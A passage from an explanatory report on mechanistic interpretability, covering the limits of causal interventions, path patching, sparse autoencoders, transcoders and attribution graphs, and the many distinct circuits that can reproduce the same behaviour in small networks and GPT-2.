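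Guo and colleagues prove that observation alone cannot generally determine the effect of an intervention. Natural prompts produce only some patterns of activation, and an intervention may produce others. Two networks could respond identically to all the natural patterns but differently to the new ones. Gradients help determine the effect because they come from the network's own computation, and a drug trial has no equivalent.

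#### Path patching can change one connection

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extends path patching, the edge intervention used in the IOI study, to any set of paths from input to output. The method treats each path as if it had its own copy of the input. Paths that are important according to the proposed explanation receive the original input, and the rest receive a different one. If the explanation is right, the output should not change.

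In the spam example, C has a single connection to the final step in the first mechanism. In the second, it has two connections, one to P and one to Q. When A and B are 0 in the second mechanism, sending C = 1 along only one of these connections leaves Y at 0, while sending it along both makes Y = 1. Path patching can separate the two mechanisms, but only if the investigator knows where the separate connections are, and someone who knows that can probably measure P and Q too. Ansanelli and colleagues suggest that edge interventions would not reveal more, but they mean interventions on arrows between measured variables, and C has only one arrow in that graph.

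#### Hidden features can be found later

An investigator who thinks of a new feature to study in a neural network can calculate it from saved activations or run the network again, then intervene on it. In a drug trial, by contrast, if no one recorded how healthy the patients were at the start, that information may be lost for good.

In the earlier example, two copying steps that were each right 90% of the time gave a final value that was right in 82% of cases. The result would be the same if one step were right 82% of the time and the other never made a mistake. For networks of noisy units, He and colleagues prove a similar result, that recordings of any length reveal only the product of the hidden units' reliabilities. Setting one hidden unit a single time was enough to distinguish between combinations of reliabilities with the same product.

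### Which claims can experiments certify?

Ansanelli and colleagues wrote about causal structures in general, so applying their theorem to the features of a network is an inference. Other researchers have argued for parts of it:

- Geiger and colleagues include leaving variables out as one of the three operations that turn a network into a simpler algorithm.
- Joshi and colleagues argue that what we can identify depends on how we interact with the model. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet.
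- Lin and Liu list assumptions that interpretability studies rely on but rarely state. Patching studies assume that the chosen components account for every causal pathway, and studies with sparse autoencoders assume that the dictionary contains every feature that matters.

The table applies this reasoning to six common claims, where X, Y and Z are parts of a network or features that the investigator can already measure.

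| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Changing X changes Y on these inputs" | Certifiable | The investigator can make the change and observe the result |
| "X acts on Y directly" | Relative to the measured features | The arrow may contain any number of hidden steps |
| "X acts only through Z" | Certifiable for the inputs and values tested | If Z is held fixed, any other active route will let X change Y |
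| "No other path contributes" | Certifiable for components on the tested inputs, but relative to the measured features if the paths run between features | The wiring lists every component, but a dictionary may omit features |
| "The intermediate step is M" | Open until someone measures M | Other steps can produce the same results |
| "This holds on all inputs" | Open | Experiments cover only a sample of inputs |

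#### Effects on tested inputs

He and colleagues give a general rule for when experiments can certify a claim. They define D* as the average information each trial provides for distinguishing the true mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. If we accept a probability α of certifying a false claim, certifying a true one takes at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. For a 5% error rate, log(1/α) is about 3, so a D* of 0.01 would require at least about 300 trials on average.

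If D* is zero, more trials don't help. In the spam example, D* is zero for the claim "the intermediate step is M" when the investigator can work only with A, B, C and Y. A method with a 5% error rate would then certify the claim at most 5% of the time, even if it is true.

He and colleagues tested their approach on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. They certified 220 of 223 claims about how few components a circuit needs to carry a piece of information that the task requires. Certifying such a claim doesn't show what steps the components perform.

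#### Direct and indirect effects

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two structures that look the same under ordinary patching. In one, A affects C only through B. In the other, A affects C directly, and B also reads A and adjusts the result. Path patching can tell them apart because it can change what A sends to C without changing what A sends to B. This shows whether a route from A to C avoids B, but not how many steps that route has.

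To test whether X acts only through Z, the investigator holds Z fixed and varies X. In the spam network with both routes, holding M at 1 hides the route through P and Q, because Y is then 1 regardless of A and B, but holding M at 0 reveals it. The investigator should therefore try several values of Z before concluding that there is no other route.

#### Other paths

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a standard account of how a small two-layer model continues repeated text. On their scale, 100% means matching the model's performance on every example, and 0% means doing no better than assuming that its two induction heads don't matter. The paths in the standard account scored 28%. A revised list scored 49%, leaving about half of the effect unexplained. The revision added paths through other first-layer heads but dropped some paths from earlier tokens that the results suggested were useful.

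They found that requiring the other paths to have no effect at all is usually too strict, because an explanation would then have to include almost the whole network or cover very few inputs. They instead measure the average effect across inputs, which can be small even if the explanation fails badly on a few of them.

#### Intermediate steps

An investigator may miss a step because many circuit methods keep a component only if ablating it changes the final output. Mueller points out that this can exclude real causes, using an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a feature can affect an intermediate step even if ablating it doesn't change the output.

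Mueller found missing steps of this kind in Pythia-70M, a small language model. An earlier study had identified a circuit that the model uses to continue numbered lists, including a feature in a later layer that promotes the next item in a sequence. Nothing in the circuit explained what activates this feature. Mueller used the same search method but measured effects on the feature instead of the final output. The new circuit included features that detect particular numbers, which feed into features for sequences of numbers and then for increasing sequences. Mueller warns that including every such dependency would make the circuit too large to interpret.

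#### All inputs

Asiaee argues that researchers should state which inputs and interventions a score averages over, because changing either changes the claim. For example, an explanation may score well when each of its variables has a 10% chance of being replaced with its value from another input, but badly when the chance is 50%.

Once the inputs and interventions are fixed, ordinary statistics can show how accurate the average is. For a score between 0 and 1, 738 randomly chosen tests are enough to estimate the average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. This assumes the researcher decides on the number of tests in advance, but Asiaee also gives methods that remain valid if the researcher checks results along the way and stops early.

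An explanation that works well on average can still fail on rare inputs. If it passes all of 1,000 random tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 0.3% of inputs of that kind. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10⁷⁰ possible prompts of 15 tokens, and 0.3% of them is more than 10⁶⁷. The spam example has only eight possible inputs, so an investigator can check them all.

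## Do feature dictionaries and attribution graphs leave out intermediate steps?

Several of the verdicts in the previous section were relative to the measured features, so they depend on how researchers obtain those features. Many researchers now train sparse autoencoders or similar models, often called dictionaries, some with tens of millions of features. They then draw graphs of how the features active on a prompt lead to the network's answer. These graphs can omit steps the network takes or include steps it doesn't.

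### How dictionaries produce features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector *x* as a sum of a few features:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Each feature has a fixed direction *d*, and *f* is how active it is on the current input. The vector *b* is the same for every input. An encoder computes a score for every feature and sets the low scores to zero. Training narrows the gap between *x* and the sum but also penalises active features, so most *f* values end up at zero. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 small. About 40 features were active on a typical token.

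The dictionaries are large because of *superposition*, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then have to overlap, so reading one feature also picks up some of the others.

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network. To follow a computation through an MLP layer, researchers use a *transcoder*, which reads the layer's input and predicts its output through sparse features. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) argues that people underestimated how big a change it was to move from autoencoders to transcoders. A transcoder models a computation, and it can predict the right output by a method that the layer does not use.

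Each feature in a *cross-layer transcoder* reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A network often repeats the same feature across layers, and a cross-layer transcoder can represent all the repeats with one feature. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced graphs built from these features in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

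### Attribution graphs and error terms

Replacing a network's MLP layers with a transcoder's predictions gives a *replacement model*. The best one for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the transcoder's prediction at each layer and token by adding an *error term*, which is the real MLP output minus that prediction. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token's position draws on the others, at their values from the original run.

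The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original, but this is no evidence that the features are right, because a worse transcoder would have larger error terms and the outputs would still match. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match also holds only on the given input, since the error terms are specific to that input.

An *attribution graph* shows the corrected model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The weight of an edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times the strength of the connection. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of strength 3 adds 6 to the second feature's score.

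For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has two main routes to "basketball". One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and the other from "Michael Jordan" to features related to basketball. Full graphs are too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the less influential nodes, typically about nine in ten.

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to an error node stops there. In one case Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled request to write malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from.

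Some of a dictionary's reconstruction error consists of features it lacks. Leask and colleagues found a feature for the phrase "make sure" in a dictionary of 1,536 features but nothing similar in one of 768. When this feature was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose from 2.23 to 2.52. Adding all the features the smaller dictionary lacked cut its average error by almost 10%.

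A larger dictionary may not remove all of a sparse autoencoder's error. Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that a linear formula applied to the activations could predict only about half of this error. They suggested that the predictable half contains features the autoencoder has not learned yet, and that the autoencoder itself introduces much of the other half.

### The completeness and replacement scores

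Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines them as follows:

- The *completeness score* is the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or tokens and not from error nodes, averaged over nodes according to their influence on the output.
- The *replacement score* is the fraction of the paths to the output, weighted by strength, that run from the prompt's tokens through features all the way.

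If every node in a chain gets 80% of its input from the node before it and 20% from an error node, the completeness score is 0.80 at any chain length. But the replacement score is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 for a chain with two steps, and 0.41 for one with four.

Ameisen and colleagues report both scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". They compare the cross-layer transcoder with *per-layer transcoders*, each of which predicts a single layer.

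| Features from | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost the same, so the difference in replacement scores may come mainly from path length. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders. In a simple chain, paths of those lengths would give replacement scores of about 0.60 and 0.40. Merging repeated features shortens the paths and raises the replacement score, but leaving out a real step would raise it too.

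Pruning a graph lowers its scores. In a graph for an acronym prompt, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. The diagrams that people read are even smaller. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these diagrams because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a math problem".

A graph can also score well but miss the main step, because error nodes record only what the transcoder failed to reconstruct in the MLP layers. The graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't show what determined where the network attended. Ameisen and colleagues tested the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because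 it had followed "Aunt" before. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, so they can't show what switched them off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer. Ameisen and colleagues found this suppression by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

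### A transcoder can use a different method

Olah built a small example in which a transcoder computes the right output in the wrong way. The network takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each, using the formula *y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A transcoder trained on random inputs easily learns this solution.

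Olah then made one input make up 5% of the training data, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature, absent from the network, that detects this whole input and outputs all three 1s at once. Using one active feature instead of three lowers the sparsity penalty, and Olah found that whether such features appear depends on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

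The difference appears if we lower the first 1 to 0.9. The network then outputs 0.9, 1 and 1. A feature could instead add the three numbers, subtract 2 and write the result in all three positions. It would match the network on the repeated input, but on this one it would output 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9.

This suggests fixing the problem by training the transcoder to respond to small changes in the input as the network does. In Olah's example, this removed the memorised feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah presents the work as preliminary and doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in a real network, where superposition blurs these responses.

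Olah also suggests that the problem may be limited because a transcoder has to match the network after every layer, which restricts how far its method can diverge from the network's. Two sorting programs whose memory had to match after every operation would probably have to be the same program. This constraint is weaker for a cross-layer transcoder, because a feature from an early layer can help produce the outputs of many later ones.

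### Cross-layer transcoders can skip steps

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a study listed at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested this on a network whose mechanism was known because the researchers had set its weights by hand. The network receives four inputs, each 1 or −1, and determines whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* also differs from *d*. It does this in two layers:

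1. The first layer computes *e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1) and *f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1), one of which is 1 if *a* and *b* differ. It computes *g* and *h* from *c* and *d* in the same way.
2. The second layer computes *i* = ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1), which is 1 if both pairs differ and otherwise 0.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. The resulting graph has an arrow from the inputs to *i* and none from *e*, *f*, *g* or *h* to *i*. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network did capture the second step.

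A one-step version is easy to write by hand. One feature is ReLU(*a* − *b* + *c* − *d* − 3), and the other three reverse the sign of *a* − *b*, of *c* − *d*, or of both. The table compares the sum of these four features with the network's calculation.

| *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | *e* + *f* | *g* + *h* | Network's *i* | One-step version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
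| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, −1, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The network and the one-step version agree on all 16 inputs made of 1s and −1s, but differ in the last row, where *a* is 2. They also differ under intervention. In the first row, setting *e* to 0 changes the network's *i* to 0, but the one-step version has no *e* and still predicts 1.

#### Why training rewards the shortcut

The training objective that Ameisen and colleagues use doesn't reward keeping intermediate steps, and its sparsity penalty is lower when one feature writes to several layers than when a separate feature writes to each. The penalty for each feature grows with the length of a vector that joins its output directions for all the layers. If a feature writes to one layer with strength 1, this vector has a length of 1. Writing to a second layer with the same strength raises the length to √2, or about 1.41, while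 activating a separate feature for the second layer would bring the total length to 2. The penalty also levels off as a feature becomes more active, so further outputs may add almost nothing to it.

Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a related effect. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven features for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer graph collapsed into features in the first layer. The per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model does this, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it.

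#### Evidence from language models

The evidence from real models is less direct. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. On several dozen prompts to Google's Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the influence in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, while influence in the per-layer graphs was spread fairly evenly across layers.

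The researchers also examined how Gemma-2-2B continues the MIT software licence, which contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The per-layer graph for "sell" included features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 others. Suppressing them made the model prefer "selling". The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these features. It mostly linked the answer directly to features for individual words, which would suggest that the model has memorised the licence.

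The researchers acknowledge that the per-layer graph could be the wrong one, because nobody knows the true mechanism here. But the verb features affect the output on other texts, so a graph without them is missing something the model can use.

#### Objections

Some readers were not convinced that a skipped step matters. One argued that it matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and asked for an example. The last row of the table above gives such an example, though for the handwritten version rather than the trained transcoder. The researchers replied that agreement on every input would still not be enough, since two people can multiply numbers by different methods and always get the same answers.

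Another reader pointed out that a single layer can compute this function, and thought the licence example might show only that one transcoder had missed one feature. The researchers answered that this network uses two steps and that the penalty makes such omissions likely, but agreed that they needed more cases. They proposed a separate penalty for each layer that a feature writes to. A reader who had tried something similar on another model saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

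### What interventions on features can confirm

As well as using the scores, Ameisen and colleagues change features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, for instance, some of its features represent the last digits and others the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last column. Suppressing those for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected if the model had added 6 to 6.

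Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first. This is good evidence that the graphs contain information about causes, but they are less reliable across more layers. One layer after a change, its effects in the corrected model and the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction), and the discrepancies grew over later layers.

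These tests are also somewhat lenient. With attention frozen, a direct effect of one feature on another is almost certain to match the graph, so only the indirect effects are informative. Ameisen and colleagues also usually changed several features at once and picked the range of layers where the effect was largest.

Such tests can fail to detect a skipped step. If A increases C through B but the graph shows a direct arrow from A to C, suppressing A will still reduce C, as the graph predicts. To detect the missing step, the investigator would have to intervene on B, but the dictionary has no feature for it. The same problem arises in causal discovery when an intermediate variable is hidden, although in a neural network a second dictionary may reveal B.

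### Different dictionaries, different features

Leask and colleagues asked whether dictionaries find a *canonical* set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of features that can't be broken down further. They counted a feature as missing from another dictionary if no feature there pointed in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 (43%) were missing from a smaller dictionary of 768.

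Larger dictionaries also divide up the same information differently. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

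To look for combinations like this, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the breakdown is far from exact, since the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions.

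Even perfect reconstruction doesn't uniquely determine the features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for activations that all lie along one direction *v*. We can get two features that add up to *v* by tilting it 60 degrees towards a perpendicular direction and 60 degrees the other way. Other angles and perpendicular directions also work, so infinitely many dictionaries reconstruct these activations without error. Ablating one of the two features removes half of *v* but also adds a component in the perpendicular direction, which the network never used.

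#### Changing only the random seed

Training a dictionary starts from random numbers, and a different starting point, or *seed*, can give different features. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of features had a close match in another dictionary of the same size. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that agreement between seeds was lower in larger dictionaries:

| Features in the dictionary | Matched under another seed |
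|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% |

Nearly half of the largest dictionary's features also appeared in all the still larger dictionaries tested, so changing the seed or size does not change every feature. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared autoencoders trained on GPT-2 with others trained on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Many features recurred across seeds for the real model, but very few did for the random one. Automatically written descriptions of the features could score well in both cases, so a convincing description is weaker evidence than recurrence across seeds.

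Features that recur across seeds may still add little to what investigators could already measure. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied transcoders for one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B and found that, in most configurations, more than half of the features shared between seeds corresponded to single neurons. Widening the transcoder revealed few new recurring features.

The training method can also change the result of an ablation. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to only one word. Ablating such a feature usually made the model less likely to produce the word. With one published family of autoencoders, however, the word returned to near its original rank 96–98% of the time, while features from two other families had lasting effects on the same base model. An investigator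 could therefore conclude that a feature is necessary or redundant depending on which dictionary they used.

### Graphs can change at the cutoff

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) identified a weakness in graphs that connect autoencoders at successive layers. Many autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero. Suppose three features score 5, 3 and 2.9, and the autoencoder keeps two. If an intervention lowers the second score to 2.8, the third feature's activation jumps from 0 to 2.9 and the second's drops from 3 to 0. A standard attribution graph keeps the original selection, so it predicts only that the second feature's activation falls from 3 to 2.8.

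Such changes are common. In five pairs of public autoencoders for small language models, ablating one feature changed the next layer's selection in 74–89% of cases. On one pair, the standard graph's predictions were typically off by 74% of the real change. Li reduced this error to 12% by predicting every feature's new score and then selecting features again. The problem was much smaller in autoencoders that keep every feature with a positive score, because their activations do not jump.

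The improved graph predicted features more accurately but predicted the model's output on a grammar task less accurately. The features that entered and left the selection implied a larger change in the activations than the model made. Attribution graphs hold the error term fixed, but it must have shifted to make up the difference, because the features and the error term have to sum to the activation.

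Li also compared graphs from different seeds. When a graph is transferred to another seed's dictionary, much of it is lost if only the features selected there are counted. Most of the lost part falls on features just below the selection cutoff, so two graphs can look more different than their dictionaries are.

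## How many different circuits explain the same behaviour?

Graphs built from learned features can differ because their dictionaries differ. Circuits made of neurons or attention heads avoid this problem, since the architecture fixes the parts and their connections. But researchers still have to choose which parts to keep, and many choices can reproduce the same behaviour.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

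Méloux and colleagues chose a network small enough that they could test every possible circuit. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when the inputs differ. They ran each circuit with every neuron and connection outside it deleted, and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

Next they tried to interpret each circuit as a series of logic gates, such as AND and OR. An interpretation gives each neuron a gate and a threshold that turns its activation into a 0 or a 1, and the gates have to be consistent with one another. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

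For example, a neuron in another of the XOR networks becomes less active as more of the inputs are 1, so which logic gate it computes depends on where we put the threshold.

| Inputs | Activation | Value if the threshold is −0.003 | Value if the threshold is 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One is 1 | between the thresholds | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

With the lower threshold, the neuron computes "not both", and with the higher one it computes "neither". A second neuron in the same layer has the same two options. XOR is 1 when "not both" is true and "neither" is false, so it needs one neuron for each gate, but either neuron can fill either role. So part of the count comes from translating an activation with three levels into a gate with two. An explanation that kept all three levels would not require choosing between these readings.

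Méloux and colleagues also tried the what-then-where approach on the first network, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR. After leaving out redundant mappings, they found 159 perfect ones, including at least one for each algorithm.

### What makes the number rise or fall

Larger networks have many more explanations. Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment on a range of logic gates, using networks with two to five neurons per hidden layer. From the smallest networks to the largest, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are too low, because the researchers tested only circuits that left out at least 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

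By contrast, training a network with three neurons in each hidden layer on more gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates. Beyond four, there was no clear change. A network trained on more tasks may have less spare capacity for alternatives. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, which might reduce the number of explanations, but their far larger number of components might increase it.

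*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) also studied small networks trained on logic tasks. Wider hidden layers again led to many more equivalent circuits, while training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with uniqueness. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to a single causal pathway, yet the number of redundant circuits grew.

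A pathway can belong to many circuits because a circuit may include parts that make no difference. Suppose a pathway needs three neurons, and four other neurons have no effect on the output. Each of the four can be included or left out, so 16 circuits contain the same pathway. The number of working circuits can therefore be larger than the number of mechanisms.

Méloux and colleagues found that choosing only the smallest circuits still left more than one explanation in their experiments. They also question whether we should reject an entirely different explanation just because its circuit has one more neuron.

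They also looked for multiple circuits in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search the whole network, so they searched only its last few layers, using the activations that the earlier layers produced on real images. They found 3,209 working circuits. Each one also works when attached to all the earlier layers, so the full network has at least that many. But the part they searched was tiny, with no more than three neurons in any layer.

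### Comparing outputs on more inputs

An XOR network has only four standard inputs, so an investigator might try to distinguish between the remaining circuits by testing other inputs, such as 0.9 and 0.1 or 10 and 0. This can rule out some circuits but may not identify a single best one. The table gives made-up outputs for a network and two of its circuits.

| Inputs | Network | Circuit A | Circuit B |
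|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 10 and 0 | 30 | 12 | 29 |

Circuit A matches the network better near the standard inputs, and circuit B matches it better far from them. Training never determined what the network should do with an input of 10, so it's unclear how much the second row should count. Even a circuit that matched the network on every input might reach its answers by different steps, as the two spam filters did.

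### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Language models have too many possible circuits to test them all. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead searched for circuits that differed as much as possible. They worked mainly with GPT-2 small, which by their count has roughly 32,500 connections between components. They looked for *standalone circuits*, which still perform the task when everything outside them is set to zero.

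Their search gives each connection *e* an adjustable number *l*ₑ, which a function σ turns into a value between 0 and 1. The higher this value, the more likely the search is to keep the connection. Training adjusts these numbers so that the circuit performs the task with few connections, and so that the rest of the model fails without it. Once the search has found a circuit *R*, the next search adds a penalty for reusing its connections:

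overlap penalty = (sum of σ(*l*ₑ) over all connections *e* in *R*) ÷ (total number of connections)

On the IOI task, where guessing would be right half the time, this produced two circuits that always gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

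The two circuits share 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections that appear in at least one of them. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, but two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46, or 1.9%. On several grammar tasks and a Python task, pairs of circuits shared 5–11% of their connections, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

The circuits overlap much more in their components than in their connections. Each uses about 70% of GPT-2's heads and MLP layers, and 64% of the components that appear in either circuit appear in both. The penalty also makes these circuits differ more than typical ones do, since two IOI circuits found without it shared 18.5% of their connections.

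Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. The resulting circuits had an average of 929 connections and an accuracy of 99.6%, but only 11 connections appeared in all 20. Those 11 were more than 90% accurate by themselves, and 20 random sets of about 929 connections would almost certainly have none in common. Chen and colleagues take the small overlap as evidence that there is no common core, but it looks more like a small core with many optional additions.

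How much circuits overlap also depends on how much of the model's behaviour they have to reproduce. Chen and colleagues ran another search method, Edge Pruning, with two goals. When circuits only had to rank the right name above the wrong one, the least similar pair shared 6% of their connections. When circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the least similar pair shared 34%.

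#### Why many circuits should exist

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for expecting many circuits. They treat each connection as adding a fixed amount to the logits, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its connections' effects. Different sets of connections can have the same sum, just as 5 + 1 and 4 + 2 do. If there are more sets than distinguishable sums, at least two sets must have nearly the same sum. Those two circuits will give the same answers if the right answer's logit leads the others by a wide enough margin.

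This argument gets weaker with every prompt we add, because the sums have to match on all of them. The proof counts sets of whole heads and MLP layers. GPT-2 small has 156 of these components, which form fewer than 10⁴⁷ sets. If we distinguish ten levels of output on each prompt, 47 prompts allow 10⁴⁷ patterns, so every set could have a different one. Counting individual connections instead increases the number of prompts needed, but that number is still finite. The proof also has to assume that the two matching circuits agree with the full model, since they could agree with each other and both differ from it.

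### Does the intact model use these circuits?

Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are all active during normal operation, unlike backup heads, which mostly take over after damage. But the search may have built working circuits out of parts that the intact model uses differently. It adjusts thousands of connections until the circuit gives the right answers while the rest of the model is switched off, which never happens in normal use.

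Removing circuit A cuts only 96 of circuit B's 1,289 connections, but the model's accuracy falls to 46%. This is hard to explain if the two circuits are independent mechanisms, because the model should still get most of the answers right using B. Either the 96 shared connections are essential to both circuits, or B works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

The smallest circuit that Chen and colleagues found also raises doubts. It has an accuracy of 86.7% and three connections: from the input to the MLP in layer 0, from that MLP to head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. Wang and colleagues had already studied this head and found that in the intact model it makes the right name less likely.

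The wiring suggests how the same head could help in the small circuit, though this would need testing. In the intact model, the head attends mainly to the right name and lowers its score. The small circuit omits every connection that determines where the head attends, so the head should spread its attention evenly over the text. If it lowers the score of each word it attends to, it will lower "John", which occurs twice, more than "Mary", which occurs once, and the right answer, "Mary", will end up with the higher score. Pruning would then have reversed the head's effect on the right answer.

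#### Is any connection indispensable?

Chen and colleagues also cut these three connections in the full model. Cutting any one of them left accuracy above 99%, so they conclude that no single connection is indispensable. Cutting any two lowered accuracy to about 31%, which is worse than guessing. The drop is surprisingly large because, once the head has lost its connection to the output, cutting its connection from the MLP can affect the answer only through components in the last two layers. The intact model seems to depend on these connections, although it may not use them in the same way as the small circuit.

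The three connections also seem to be necessary as a group for standalone IOI circuits. When Chen and colleagues banned all three, their search found no circuit more than 80% accurate. It did find accurate circuits when they split the task by the order of the names, and they conclude that the group is dispensable too, but splitting the task makes it easier. When every prompt is like "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is always the first name, so a circuit can succeed without detecting the repeated name.

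A useful control would be to run the same search on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. If the search found accurate circuits there too, a circuit's accuracy would be weak evidence about what the trained model does.

### Many circuits, one mechanism

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a more direct test of whether differences between circuits matter. The researchers used a copying task in which a model reads a sequence such as "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C", and has to continue with "D". They made four versions, each with words from a different frequency band, and a fifth that mixed words according to how often they occur in ordinary text. The task is the same in every version, so there is no obvious reason for the mechanism to change.

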